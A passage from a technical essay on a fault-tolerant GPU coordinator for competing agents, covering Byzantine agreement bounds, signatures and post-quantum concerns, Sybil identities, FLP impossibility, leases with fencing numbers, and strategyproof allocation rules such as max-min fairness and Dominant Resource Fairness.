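where T₀ is the starting time, μ the longest time a message can take to produce and deliver, and τ the largest difference between two honest clocks. If μ is one second and τ a tenth of a second, three rounds take 3.3 seconds. With f = 333, the replicas would wait for more than six minutes.

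Some of this waiting is unavoidable. In *Bounds on Worst-Case Responsiveness for Agreement Algorithms*, Attiya and Welch compare the longest delay the network allows with the longest that actually occurs in a run. With signatures and more than 3f replicas, the time to reach agreement can depend on the actual delay alone. With 3f or fewer, every deterministic algorithm has runs that last at least as long as the maximum allowed delay. Suppose f = 1 and the network allows one second, but messages normally arrive in ten milliseconds. Three replicas sometimes have to wait the full second, while four can finish in a small multiple of ten milliseconds. The shorter wait may be reason enough to add a fourth replica.

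### Why many opinions need an honest majority

The signed-messages algorithm solves *broadcast*, in which one sender has a figure and the others must agree on it. In *consensus*, every replica starts with its own figure, and if all the honest replicas start with the same one, they must settle on it. Attiya and Welch note that signatures make broadcast solvable for any number of liars, but consensus still requires an honest majority (n > 2f).

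Relaying A's request is a broadcast problem, but deciding whether GPU 7 is idle is a consensus problem when each replica has checked for itself. Suppose there are four replicas and up to two may lie. R1 and R2 report that the GPU is idle, and R3 and R4 report that it is busy. All four sign their reports and otherwise follow the protocol. If R3 and R4 are lying, both honest replicas found the GPU idle and must decide "idle". If R1 and R2 are lying, the honest replicas must decide "busy". The messages and their genuine signatures are the same in both cases, so no protocol can reach the right decision in both.

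A group of five replicas can tolerate two dishonest members. Each replica broadcasts its report with Dolev and Strong's algorithm, which gives all the honest replicas the same list of five entries. At least three entries come from honest replicas, so if the honest replicas found the same result, the majority is correct.

Agents receive the coordinator's decisions without taking part in the rounds, so they also need a majority of the replicas to be honest. If two of four replicas lie, the honest two can sign one grant and the liars can sign a different one. An agent then has two signed replies for each version and cannot tell which is correct. Signatures let replicas agree with each other however many of them lie, but a coordinator with outside clients still needs at least 2f + 1 replicas to tolerate f liars. If the bound on message delay is unknown or holds only eventually, it needs 3f +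 1 even with signatures, which is why Castro and Liskov's protocol uses four replicas to tolerate one liar.

### What a valid signature does not prove

If messages are signed and B checks the signatures, C can no longer make B obey its messages by writing "R1" and "R2" on them. A language-model agent that reads its orders as ordinary text may not check the signatures. An agent that does check can conclude only that someone with the right key signed those words at some time.

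A signer may send contradictory messages to different recipients. If R4 approves GPU 3 for both agent A and agent B, both signatures are valid. If A and B compare their messages, the two together prove to any third party that R4, or someone with its key, signed conflicting approvals. This prevents a double grant only if the agents compare messages before they start work. The signed-messages algorithm includes this comparison by making recipients exchange signed messages before they decide.

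An order may also be out of date. Suppose the coordinator properly withdrew B's grant on Monday and gave B a new grant of the same GPUs on Tuesday. On Wednesday, C sends B a copy of Monday's order, and the copied signature is still valid. Lamport and colleagues recommend adding a sequence number to each message so that no two are identical. If Monday's order was number 57 and Tuesday's grant was 58, B ignores any order numbered 57 or lower. B has to remember the last number it accepted, even after a restart. Sequence numbers don't reveal a message that never arrived, so if C blocks order 59, B carries on under grant 58 until it expires.

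If the whole coordinator signs with a single key, anyone who steals it can forge any grant, and the forged signatures are indistinguishable from real ones. *Threshold signatures* reduce this risk by giving each replica a share of the private key. Producing a signature takes a fixed number of shares, here three of the four, so a thief with only one can't sign anything. Agents check the result with one public key, as they would an ordinary signature.

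A stolen share can still do as much damage as another lying replica. If R4 is Byzantine and has stolen R3's share, the group in effect has two liars, enough to get valid signatures on two conflicting grants. A synchronous group whose replicas sign separately can tolerate slightly more. According to *Homonyms with forgeable identifiers*, it needs more than f + k signing identities, where k again counts the liars' own identities as well as the stolen ones. Four replicas can therefore withstand one liar and one stolen key, but not a second stolen key.

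The content of a signed message may be false. If A needs 2 GPUs and signs a request for 4, the signature proves that A asked for 4, but no cryptographic method can check how many it needs. The signature can still help later, because A can't deny the request if someone shows that its work needed only 2.

### One agent under several names

A signature connects a message to a key, but it doesn't show how many keys one person has. Suppose C needs 10 GPUs and registers as three agents, C1, C2 and C3, each with its own valid key. They state needs of 4, 3 and 3 GPUs, which add up to C's real need.

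Max-min fairness now divides the 12 GPUs among five agents. It raises all of them to 2, which satisfies A and leaves two GPUs. B, C1, C2 and C3 share these equally and end up with 2.5 each, so C's total rises from 6 to 7.5. The more names C uses, the more it gains:

| Agents that C registers | Stated needs | A gets | B gets | C gets in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4, 3 and 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
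| 5 | 2 each | 1.7 | 1.7 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 1 each | 1 | 1 | 10 |

If the coordinator hands out only whole GPUs, the tie-breaking rule also matters. With three extra agents called C1, C2 and C3, the alphabetical rule gives one of the last two GPUs to B and one to C1, so C gets 7. If C calls them AA, AB and AC instead, they come before B, and C gets 8.

Max-min fairness keeps C from gaining by exaggerating its need, but it takes the list of agents as given.

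*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) named the attack in which one computer poses as many. Peer-to-peer systems guard against hostile computers by spreading work over many machines, which fails if one machine can pose as several. Douceur showed that, without a central authority, such attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. All participants would need roughly equal resources, and they would have to coordinate their checks so that one machine could not pass as several by answering for each in turn. Agents that compete for compute are a poor fit for the first assumption, since an agent that already holds 6 GPUs can do three times as much work as one that holds 2. *The Sybil Attack in Sensor Networks* (Newsome, Shi and colleagues, 2004) lists resource allocation among the functions that these attacks can badly damage.

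A compute coordinator can act as the central authority and certify each agent, but it must ensure that nobody gets two certificates. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for this. A company can rely on its payroll, and a cloud provider on verified payment details, which are harder to multiply than keys. The coordinator can then give each user one share and let the user's agents divide it. C would get 6 GPUs no matter how many names it used. This also suits honest users, who may have reasons to run several agents.

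False identities also threaten the replicas if anyone can add a replica. Three honest replicas can tolerate a hostile newcomer that adds one, for a total of four. If the newcomer adds a second, two of the five replicas are hostile, and tolerating two takes seven in total. Most work on agreement, including Attiya and Welch's, avoids this problem by assuming a known, fixed set of participants.

### Several replicas under one name

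The opposite can also happen. A company might run three replicas behind one certificate, so that the others can't tell which of them sent a message. Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and colleagues (2013), in *Byzantine agreement with homonyms*, asked how many different identifiers n replicas need when some of them share one. Their answer, which first appeared in 2011 in *Byzantine Agreement with Homonyms*, depends on timing. If ℓ is the number of identifiers, a synchronous system needs

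ℓ ≥ 3f + 1,

and a partially synchronous one needs

ℓ > (n + 3f)/2.

In the synchronous case, the old threshold applies to the number of identifiers, so adding replicas under existing identifiers makes no difference. In the partially synchronous case, adding them can make agreement impossible. With one liar and six identifiers, agreement is possible among seven or eight replicas but not among nine, even if the ninth is honest.

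Rewriting the formula as 2ℓ − n > 3f helps to explain this, because 2ℓ − n is the smallest number of identifiers that can belong to only one replica. The condition therefore guarantees more than 3f unshared identifiers. With six identifiers, eight replicas leave at least four unshared, but nine may leave only three. Operators can avoid the problem by giving every replica its own key.

### The assumption that nobody can forge a signature

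Lamport and colleagues admit that no scheme can make forgery impossible, because a signature is only data and a faulty machine could produce the right data by luck. Designers can make this as unlikely as they wish.

Simple arithmetic is enough to protect signatures against random faults. In one scheme that Lamport and colleagues describe, a replica multiplies its message by a secret odd number K and keeps the remainder after dividing by P, a power of two. With K = 5 and P = 16, the signature of the message 3 is 15. For a large P, a machine that malfunctions at random has about one chance in P of producing the right signature. But an attacker who sees the message 3 with the signature 15 can easily work out that K is 5, and can then sign anything. Signatures that withstand deliberate attack rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, such as factoring very large numbers,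 the basis of RSA.

In December 2026 this assumption became less certain for some of the cryptography in use. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each company, in tests of models it had not yet released, had discovered flaws in cryptographic methods now used online. The flaws are mathematical, so correcting the software won't remove them. The companies say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms that the US standards institute NIST chose to withstand quantum computers. They plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. On December 2, the NSA and two other US agencies also said they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

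The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so operators can't tell whether their signatures are affected. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects what others had said or inferred by December 4. The head of Cloudflare, a network company that had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. The security expert Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, was broken in the cryptographers' sense, which doesn't necessarily mean that an attack is practical. None of this is confirmed, but a coordinator that signs with RSA or P-256 has good reason to plan a replacement.

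A practical way to compute private keys from public ones would defeat the design. The limit f assumes that an attacker has to take over replicas one at a time. If all four signed with the same broken scheme, the attacker could obtain all four keys without entering any machine. Threshold signatures wouldn't help, because the attacker could compute the complete key from the public one. Short grants wouldn't help either, because the attacker could sign new ones. Changing keys often would help only if computing a key took longer than the key remained in use.

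The post-quantum standards are the obvious replacement. NIST (2026) says it remains confident in them and urges organisations to switch faster. Its signature standard, ML-DSA, is based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In November 2026 Anthropic released a separate attack on some lattice problems, which requires a quantum computer. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, found that against ML-DSA this attack takes vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach, but the group expects it to improve.

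Researchers have also had less time to find weaknesses in newer schemes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, another signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The attack did not affect any production system.

The new signatures are larger. Cloudflare lists 64 bytes for a signature with the elliptic-curve scheme Ed25519 and 2,420 bytes for the smallest version of ML-DSA. Three replicas' signatures on a grant would grow from 192 bytes to about 7 kilobytes, which hardly matters. The increase matters more for long chains of signatures. With f = 333, a message in the last round of Dolev and Strong's algorithm has 334 signatures, which total about 21 kilobytes with Ed25519 and more than 800 with ML-DSA.

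CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics, and systems that let operators quickly replace a scheme that fails. A coordinator could sign every grant with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA, so that a forger would have to break both. Agents have to reject any grant that lacks either signature, because an agent that accepts Ed25519 alone gains no protection from ML-DSA.

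## Theorems on delay: when a coordinator must stop or risk granting twice

Signatures don't help when a message hasn't arrived. When the other replicas stop hearing from R4, they can wait, possibly forever, or go ahead and risk contradicting a decision R4 has already made. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol can always avoid both risks if message delays have no bound.

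### One possible crash is enough

Suppose the replicas must decide whether GPU 3 goes to A or to B, and each starts out favouring one of them. The theorem concerns three requirements:

- No two replicas decide differently.
- Both outcomes are possible, depending on what the replicas favour at the start.
- Some replica eventually decides, even if one replica crashes.

No deterministic protocol meets all three in an asynchronous system, where replicas have no synchronised clocks and cannot tell a crashed replica from a slow one. This holds even if no replica lies, at most one crashes, and the network eventually delivers every message correctly and exactly once.

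The proof assumes that some protocol meets the requirements and derives a contradiction. A situation is *undecided* if the protocol could still reach either outcome from it, and *settled* if it could reach only one.

First, at least one starting situation is undecided. If all were settled, some would lead to A and others to B. We could turn one that leads to A into one that leads to B by changing one replica's preference at a time, and one of those changes, say to R4, would switch the outcome. But if R4 crashes before sending anything, the other three can't tell the situations before and after that change apart, so they must decide the same way in both. One of those two situations was therefore undecided.

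Second, the network can deliver any waiting message and leave the outcome undecided, if it first lets the right other steps happen. Suppose this failed for some message to R4. Then there would be a step such that delivering the message before it settles the outcome on A, and delivering the message after it settles the outcome on B. If another replica takes that step, the order makes no difference, so the outcome would have to be both A and B. If R4 takes the step, suppose R4 falls silent just before it. The other three must be able to decide without R4. If they choose A, R4 may only have been slow, and when it resumes it can still take the path that settles on B, which is a contradiction. If they choose B, R4 can still take the path that settles on A, which contradicts their choice in the same way.

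The network can therefore start from an undecided state and deliver the oldest message to each replica in turn without any replica ever deciding, even though every message arrives and no replica crashes. This is possible because any one replica might crash, so the protocol must be able to decide without it.

Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer, in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus* (1987), found that the result holds even if all replicas work in lockstep, provided that messages can be delayed arbitrarily and arrive out of order. They explain that a crash can hide the decisive step from the other replicas. If delay is bounded, the messages sent in that step reach the other replicas within the bound.

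### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that an endless run exists, but such a run may be very unlikely. Fischer and colleagues say that their result doesn't make agreement impossible in practice, and they give a protocol that always decides if a majority of the replicas are running at the start and none crashes later.

Replicas can get around the theorem by making random choices. If they are evenly divided between A and B, each can toss a coin, and eventually enough of the coins match. Endless runs remain possible, but their probability is zero. Some randomised protocols need only a constant number of rounds on average, according to Decentralized Thoughts (2019). *Optimal Subcubic Byzantine Agreement with Plain PKI* (2026) cites asynchronous protocols whose expected communication grows almost in proportion to the number of replicas.

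The more common approach is to give up the third requirement while the network is unreliable. PBFT and Chubby, a service that Google's programs use to claim exclusive control of something, both do this. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) explains that the underlying protocol needs no timing assumptions for safety and uses clocks only to make progress. Chubby's replicas can crash but are assumed not to send false messages, so three out of five are enough to continue.

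### How many replicas an unreliable network requires

Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer's *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988) gives the smallest number of replicas that can tolerate f failures under partial synchrony. These thresholds, listed in the table, are the same whether the delay bound is unknown or holds only eventually.

| Type of failure | Synchronous | Partially synchronous | Asynchronous |
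|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | f | 2f + 1 | impossible |
| Failure to send or receive some messages | f | 2f + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, with signatures | f | 3f + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine, without signatures | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | impossible |

An entry of f means any number of replicas may fail. For signed messages, this applies only to broadcast, not consensus. The last column covers only deterministic protocols.

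Signatures greatly reduce the number of replicas needed in a synchronous network, but they do not reduce it in a partially synchronous one, because messages can arrive late. If messages always arrive on time and only the replicas' speeds are unpredictable, 2f + 1 replicas are enough with signed messages, provided that the initial figures are also signed.

If a designer tries to avoid the higher threshold by treating any replica that misses a time limit as faulty, a limit that is too short may soon lead the protocol to count every replica as faulty. The protocol guarantees nothing about the decisions of faulty replicas. In a preliminary version of the paper, Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1984) add that late messages are much more common than broken machines, so this approach would require far more replicas than the real failures do.

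With n = 3f + 1 replicas and signatures, their protocol reaches a decision within 4(n + 1) rounds after the network recovers, or 20 rounds for four replicas. The network needs to work properly only for that long. Before then, the replicas may make no progress, but they can't make conflicting decisions. Any conflict would occur at some definite moment, and the network could recover just afterwards. A protocol that is correct in every run where the network eventually recovers must therefore also avoid conflicts in runs where it never does.

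Roughgarden describes the thinking behind this model: outages and attacks are inevitable, but they should end, and the protocol should then recover quickly.

### How three replicas grant one GPU twice

Three replicas that sign their messages can tolerate one Byzantine replica among them in a synchronous network, but three scenarios show that they can't in a partially synchronous one.

| Scenario | R1 | R2 | R3 | Result |
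|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Honest, favours A | Honest, favours A | Crashed | R1 and R2 grant GPU 3 to A |
| 2 | Crashed | Honest, favours B | Honest, favours B | R2 and R3 grant GPU 3 to B |
| 3 | Honest, favours A | Byzantine | Honest, favours B | R1 grants it to A, and R3 grants it to B |

In scenario 1, R1 and R2 must decide without R3, because the protocol has to survive one crash. They must also choose A, because R3 might be honest but slow, and all three replicas might favour A. Suppose they take ten seconds. In scenario 2, R2 and R3 choose B for the same reasons, also in ten seconds.

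In scenario 3, messages between R1 and R3 take longer than ten seconds. R2 sends R1 what it would have sent in scenario 1, and sends R3 what it would have sent in scenario 2. R1 can't distinguish this from scenario 1, so it grants GPU 3 to A, and R3 can't distinguish it from scenario 2, so it grants GPU 3 to B. R2 signs both grants, so each agent gets the two matching replies it needs and starts work on GPU 3.

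R2 forged nothing, and its own signatures would expose it if R1 and R3 compared messages, but they hear from each other only after deciding. In a synchronous network, R1 and R3 would have known how long to wait for each other's messages before deciding. The same argument applies to larger groups if each of the three replicas is replaced by a set of at most f replicas, so it rules out any n ≤ 3f.

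Secure hardware doesn't necessarily help. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs only approved software, so R2's owner can't instruct it to sign contradictory messages. But if the environment has no permanent storage, the owner can restart it from an earlier state, and it will then sign a grant to B with no record of the one it signed to A. Decentralized Thoughts (2023) shows that the 3f + 1 bound still applies against this attack.

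A fourth replica prevents the double grant, because any two quorums then share an honest replica. If R1 can reach only R2, it has two of the three approvals it needs and must wait.

### What a grant's expiry assumes about clocks

Agreement on a list of grants doesn't ensure that agents stop on time. When B's grant expires, the coordinator may properly reassign GPUs 3 to 6 while B is still using them. In the model of *Optimal Signature-Free Consensus Made Simple* (2026), clocks can drift by any amount until the network settles, and the replicas still never disagree. A lease isn't safe under such drift, because it relies on the clocks.

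Gray and Cheriton distinguish dangerous clock errors from wasteful ones. If the coordinator's clock runs fast or the agent's runs slow, the coordinator may reassign the GPUs before the agent stops. The opposite errors only make the agent stop early. Suppose the coordinator's clock is 1 percent fast and B's is 1 percent slow, which are large errors for computer clocks. For a one-hour grant, the coordinator's hour ends after 59 minutes and 24 seconds, and B's after 60 minutes and 36 seconds, so the allowance ε must be at least 72 seconds. The clocks can show different times of day if the coordinator states the grant's length and the difference between the clocks' speeds has a known limit.

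A coordinator that loses its list of grants in a restart must wait until the longest one could have expired before it reassigns anything, or risk granting the same GPUs twice. With one-hour grants, that wait could leave GPUs idle for most of an hour. Gray and Cheriton thought a detailed record on disk was worth keeping only when leases last much longer than a restart, as compute grants usually do.

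### An agent that returns too late

Even perfect clocks don't protect against an agent that freezes. Kleppmann (2016) describes programs that stop for several minutes while the system reclaims memory, and an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds. He proposes giving each new grant a higher number than the last. The agent includes this number in every command, and the machine that holds the GPUs refuses any command whose number is lower than the highest it has seen.

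Here is a case in which B freezes for 90 seconds:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The coordinator grants GPUs 3 to 6 to B for one hour, as grant 71. |
| 10:59:50 | B checks the clock, finds ten seconds left and prepares a command to start a short task. B then freezes. |
| 11:00:00 | Grant 71 expires. |
| 11:00:05 | After an allowance for clock error, the coordinator grants the GPUs to C, as grant 72. C starts a job, and the GPU machine records the number 72. |
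| 11:01:20 | B resumes where it left off and sends its command, marked 71. The GPU machine refuses it. |

Without the numbers, B's task would have started alongside C's job. Checking the clock one last time doesn't prevent this, because B can freeze between the check and the command. A small demonstration from the developers of etcd, a program that distributed systems use to store shared settings, reproduces both the failure and the remedy.

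GPU jobs need a further rule. Kleppmann's example is a write to a file, which finishes quickly, but a job that B started under grant 71 could still be running when C arrives with grant 72. When the GPU machine first receives 72, it must also stop anything B started under 71. It must store 72 permanently, or it would accept B's requests again after a restart.

The numbers must never repeat or go backwards. Kleppmann suspects that producing them on several machines requires a full agreement protocol. A coordinator that uses PBFT already has one, and can number each grant by its place in the order of operations. Since a Byzantine agent could put a made-up number such as 999 on its command, the GPU machine should also check that f + 1 replicas signed the grant.

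Kleppmann's article criticized Redlock, a method for claiming a lock on a majority of five servers. In one of his examples, client 1 obtains the lock from servers A, B and C. The clock on C jumps forward, so C's record of the lock expires early, and client 2 then obtains the lock from C, D and E. C follows the protocol, but its bad clock has the same effect as R2's false messages in the three-replica proof.

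In reply, Redlock's designer, Salvatore Sanfilippo (writing as antirez, 2016), agreed that Redlock should use a clock that can't jump, but argued that it then needs only a limit on how fast or slow each clock runs. He also pointed out that Redlock checks the time again after obtaining the lock, which catches delays up to that point. Both men recognise that a freeze after the check defeats any lock that expires. Sanfilippo's main objection to numbering was that people often use locks because the resource can't check anything, for example when a program moves a physical object or calls an outside service. He also asked why a resource that can reject conflicting commands would need a strong lock.

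The objection is weaker for GPUs, because the machine that holds them runs software that can compare two numbers, and the coordinator still has to decide who goes next. It is stronger when an agent uses its grant to buy computing time from an outside company whose systems don't check the numbers.

Chubby uses both numbering and delay. A server that can check numbers refuses outdated ones. For servers that can't, Chubby keeps a lock unavailable for up to a minute after its holder fails or becomes unreachable. Burrows calls this delay imperfect, and a command can still arrive after it ends. In the timeline, even if the coordinator had kept GPUs 3 to 6 idle until 11:01:00, B's command would have arrived 20 seconds after C's grant began.

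### Idle GPUs or double allocation

A designer has to choose in advance what the coordinator will do when it can't reach some replicas or agents. Suppose a network failure separates R1 and R2 from R3 and R4. Neither pair has a quorum of three, so the coordinator issues no new grants, and GPUs become idle as the old grants expire. A quorum of two would let both pairs keep working, but they might grant the same GPU twice.

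A company with two sites could avoid some of this by dividing the pool beforehand, giving each site six GPUs and four replicas of its own. Both sites would then keep working if the link between them failed, but neither could use the other's idle GPUs. *Cassandra* (2026) presents a protocol for networks that split repeatedly, which guarantees partial progress for replicas that can still reach one another in time. Even so, two separated groups can't both be free to make final grants of the same GPU.

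The length of the grants also affects how much compute is wasted. If B holds four GPUs for an hour and crashes after five minutes, waiting for the grant to expire wastes 220 GPU-minutes. With five-minute grants that B has to renew, the loss is at most 20. But if the coordinator is down for ten minutes, every five-minute grant runs out and all 12 GPUs are idle for at least five minutes, a loss of 60 GPU-minutes or more. Most one-hour grants would have continued through the outage.

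Agents can lose less work to short grants by suspending it instead of abandoning it. A Chubby client whose lease runs out stops acting on its stored data and waits another 45 seconds by default. Chubby usually elects a new master within a few seconds, though it sometimes takes 30, so the client can often carry on as before.

Numbered grants are a better solution when the GPU machine enforces them. The machine can let B continue past the deadline until a command with a higher number arrives, then stop B's job and start C's. The GPUs stay busy during an outage, and two agents never use them at once. Numbering doesn't cover effects outside the machine, such as payments or messages that B's job sends after its grant has expired.

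Where no machine can enforce the numbers, the choice depends on how much harm a collision would do. Kleppmann separates locks that save effort from locks that protect correctness. If the first kind fails, two machines do the same work and someone pays a few cents more, whereas a failure of the second kind may corrupt a file or give a patient the wrong dose of a drug.

The same comparison works for compute. Let k be the number of GPUs, w the minutes of waiting that early reassignment would save, p the probability that the old agent is still running, and L the GPU-minutes of work that a collision would destroy. Early reassignment is worthwhile on average if

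p·L < k·w.

Suppose B has stopped responding with ten minutes left of its time on four GPUs, so waiting wastes 40 GPU-minutes. If a collision would crash a job that has run on those GPUs for five hours without saving its progress, L is 1,200 GPU-minutes, and the coordinator should reassign the GPUs early only if the chance that B is still running is below one in 30. If both agents run short, repeatable tasks and a collision would destroy only 20 GPU-minutes of work, the coordinator should reassign the GPUs at once.

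This calculation assumes that agents go silent by accident. A Byzantine agent can go silent on purpose and return when a collision would do the most damage, so past failure rates are little help in estimating p. If L is large and the GPU machine can't block the old agent, waiting is safer, although a Byzantine agent may still ignore the deadline.

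## Allocation theory: agreement on false reports of need

Suppose A needs 2 GPUs but signs a request for 10. It sends the same request to all four replicas, and they all report it accurately. They agree that A asked for 10 and grant each agent 4 GPUs, as they would if A had asked for 4. The agreement protocol worked correctly, because every replica recorded the request A sent.

### What validity conditions can check

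Validity conditions limit what the replicas may agree on. *On the Validity of Consensus* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) treats every such condition as a function that takes the list of values the honest participants propose and returns the set of decisions they may reach. The table applies some common conditions to A's request, which every honest replica received as 10.

| Condition | What it requires | Effect here |
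|---|---|---|
| Weak validity | If all replicas are honest and propose the same value, they decide on it | They record 10 if none is faulty |
| Strong validity | If all honest replicas propose the same value, they decide on it | They record 10 |
| Correct-proposal validity | The decision is a value that an honest replica proposed | They record 10 |
| Median validity | The decision is close to the median of the honest proposals | They record 10 or something close |
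| External validity | The decision passes a test fixed in advance | They may record 10 if it passes |

Strong validity requires the replicas to record the false figure. A's real need can't affect the result because it isn't an input to the function. If A really needed 10, the replicas would receive the same messages and do the same thing. Adding replicas, signatures or rounds of messages wouldn't help them distinguish the two cases.

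Making A a participant in the protocol doesn't help either. If A starts with a false figure but follows every step, it counts as honest under the theorems. If it counts as Byzantine, validity doesn't constrain its figure. *Time-Free and Timer-Based Assumptions Can Be Combined to Solve Authenticated Byzantine Consensus* (2015) points out that a Byzantine participant may not have a definite proposal, since it can initially propose different values to different recipients.

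Median validity is useful when several replicas measure the same thing, such as the number of idle GPUs, but only A knows its own need. External validity requires the agreed value to pass a test. Blockchains have revived interest in it, since the test can be that nobody spends the same coin twice. A coordinator could use a test to reject a request for 13 GPUs from a pool of 12, or one that exceeds A's quota. A request for 10 would pass unless the replicas had some evidence of what A's work requires.

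Civit and colleagues also prove that in a partially synchronous network with n ≤ 3f, replicas can satisfy only trivial validity conditions, which allow some fixed decision whatever the participants propose. The coordinator therefore needs the fourth replica to tie its records to A's requests at all. The allocation rule determines whether A has a reason to request what it needs.

### One exaggerated claim under two rules

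A simple alternative to max-min fairness divides the GPUs in proportion to the agents' claims. The table compares the two rules when B and C honestly claim 4 and 10 GPUs.

| Rule | A claims | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Proportional | 10 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Max-min | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Max-min | 10 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under the proportional rule, A gets half a GPU less than it needs if it reports honestly, and more than it can use if it claims 10. A claim of 2.8 would give it exactly 2. B and C have the same reason to exaggerate. If no agent may claim more than the whole pool, claims of 4, 8 and 12 are stable, because no agent can do better by changing its own claim. These claims give the agents 2, 4 and 6 GPUs, the same as max-min fairness with honest claims, but each agent has to guess what the others will claim.

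Under max-min fairness, A's claim only determines when the coordinator stops raising A's share. Claiming more than it needs can only get A GPUs it can't use, and claiming less may leave it with too few. Max-min fairness is therefore *strategyproof*, meaning that no agent gains by misreporting its need. Ghodsi and colleagues call it the only "reasonable" rule that is strategyproof and also guarantees each of n users 1/n of the resource if they want that much.

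Strategyproofness deters A only if A cares only about its own work. If A wants to delay C's job, it can claim 10, which takes two GPUs from C, and lose nothing itself. An agent that habitually asks for 10 as a precaution does the same damage unintentionally.

The equal share limits that damage. With G GPUs and n agents, an honest agent always gets at least

min(its need, G/n),

which for C is 4 GPUs. A can't push C below that even by claiming 10,000. The proportional rule has no such floor, and if A claimed 1,000, C would get about an eighth of a GPU. Because the floor depends on n, it is only as reliable as the coordinator's check for false identities.

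The floor can still be far below what an agent would get if everyone were honest. Suppose 100 agents share 100 GPUs and only one of them has work to do. That agent gets all 100 if the others are honest, 50 if one of them falsely claims 100, and 1 if they all do.

### Dominant Resource Fairness

Most jobs need memory as well as processors, and users need them in different proportions. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extended max-min fairness to this case. A user's *dominant resource* is the one it takes the largest fraction of, and that fraction is its *dominant share*. Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) applies max-min fairness to the dominant shares.

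Their example has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory:

| | One task needs | Fraction of processors | Fraction of memory | Dominant resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 1 processor, 4 GB | 1/9 | 2/9 | Memory |
| User 2 | 3 processors, 1 GB | 1/3 | 1/18 | Processors |

If user 1 runs x tasks and user 2 runs y, equal dominant shares mean 2x/9 = y/3. The processors run out first, when x + 3y = 9. The solution is x = 3 and y = 2. User 1 gets 3 processors and 12 GB, and user 2 gets 6 processors and 2 GB, so both have two thirds of their dominant resource. The remaining 4 GB of memory is unused because neither user can run another task without more processors. A scheduler can approach this division by always giving the next task to the user with the smallest dominant share.

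DRF has four main properties. No user would do better with a separate 1/n slice of the cluster, and no user gains by lying about what its tasks need. No user would prefer another's allocation, and no user can get more unless another gets less.

Other rules lack at least one of these properties. *Asset fairness* equalises users' total shares, summed across resources, which can leave a user in a two-user cluster with less than half of every resource. Economists' preferred method gives every user an equal share of every resource and lets them trade in a competitive market. In the example, the market gives user 2 about 55 percent of the processors, but user 2 can raise this to 60 percent by falsely reporting that its tasks need 2 GB each instead of 1.

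Under DRF, a lie can harm the liar as well as others. Suppose user 1 claims to need 2 processors per task instead of 1. Equalising the dominant shares now gives each user half of its dominant resource, so user 1 can run 2.25 tasks instead of 3, and user 2 can run 1.5 instead of 2. This loss would deter a selfish user, but a malicious one might accept it.

Ghodsi and colleagues report that cluster users gamed earlier allocation rules. One cloud provider had separate quotas for map and reduce, two stages of data processing. Some users found that the map quota was low, so they ran map work in the reduce slots. A search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example 80 percent of the time, and users ran pointless loops to reach the target. Ghodsi and colleagues don't name either company or say how common this was, but the examples show that people will put effort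 into defeating an allocation rule.

DRF's guarantees assume that the cluster is one large machine. Wang, Li and Liang (2014), in *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers*, divide the same 9 processors and 18 GB between two servers, one with 1 processor and 14 GB and the other with 8 processors and 4 GB. User 1 can then run only two of its three tasks, one on each server. Their extension, DRFH, equalises users' dominant shares of the whole pool, subject to what fits on each server. They prove that users can't run more tasks by lying, even if several coordinate their lies.

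### Credits for needs that change over time

Max-min fairness treats each division separately. Suppose A uses all 12 GPUs for six nights while C has no work. On the seventh night both want the whole pool, and each gets 6. C gets no credit for the nights it used nothing. *Incentives in Dominant Resource Fair Allocation under Dynamic Demands* calls this extremely unfair over longer periods and studies a version of DRF that takes past allocations into account. This version weakens strategyproofness, because a user can gain by lying, but by no more than a factor of 1 + ρ, where ρ measures how much the importance of a resource differs between users.

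Another approach, described in *Karma* (2023), is to use credits. Users earn credits when others borrow resources they have given up, and spend credits when they borrow. *Karma* reports guarantees of efficiency, strategyproofness and fairness. However, *Credit Fairness* (2026) says that nobody has formally analysed Karma when the parameter α is above zero, and that it is still an open question whether Karma is strategyproof in the sense that *Credit Fairness* uses.

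Both approaches still rely on stated needs. In a *pseudo-market*, agents instead bid for the resource with credits that have no other use. Banerjee, Fikioris and Tardos (2023), in *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources*, designed one for equipment such as a telescope, which one user may hold for many rounds:

1. At the start, each agent receives credits in proportion to its fair share. Over T rounds, an agent with share α gets αT credits.
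2. Whenever the resource is free, each agent can state how many rounds it wants and how much it bids per round. A bid for more than one round must be at least the reserve price r.
3. The agent with the highest bid per round wins, pays that amount for every round it reserved, and keeps the resource until the reservation ends.

The coordinator does not need agents to report their needs. An agent can still pretend that its work is urgent, but doing so leaves it with fewer credits for later.

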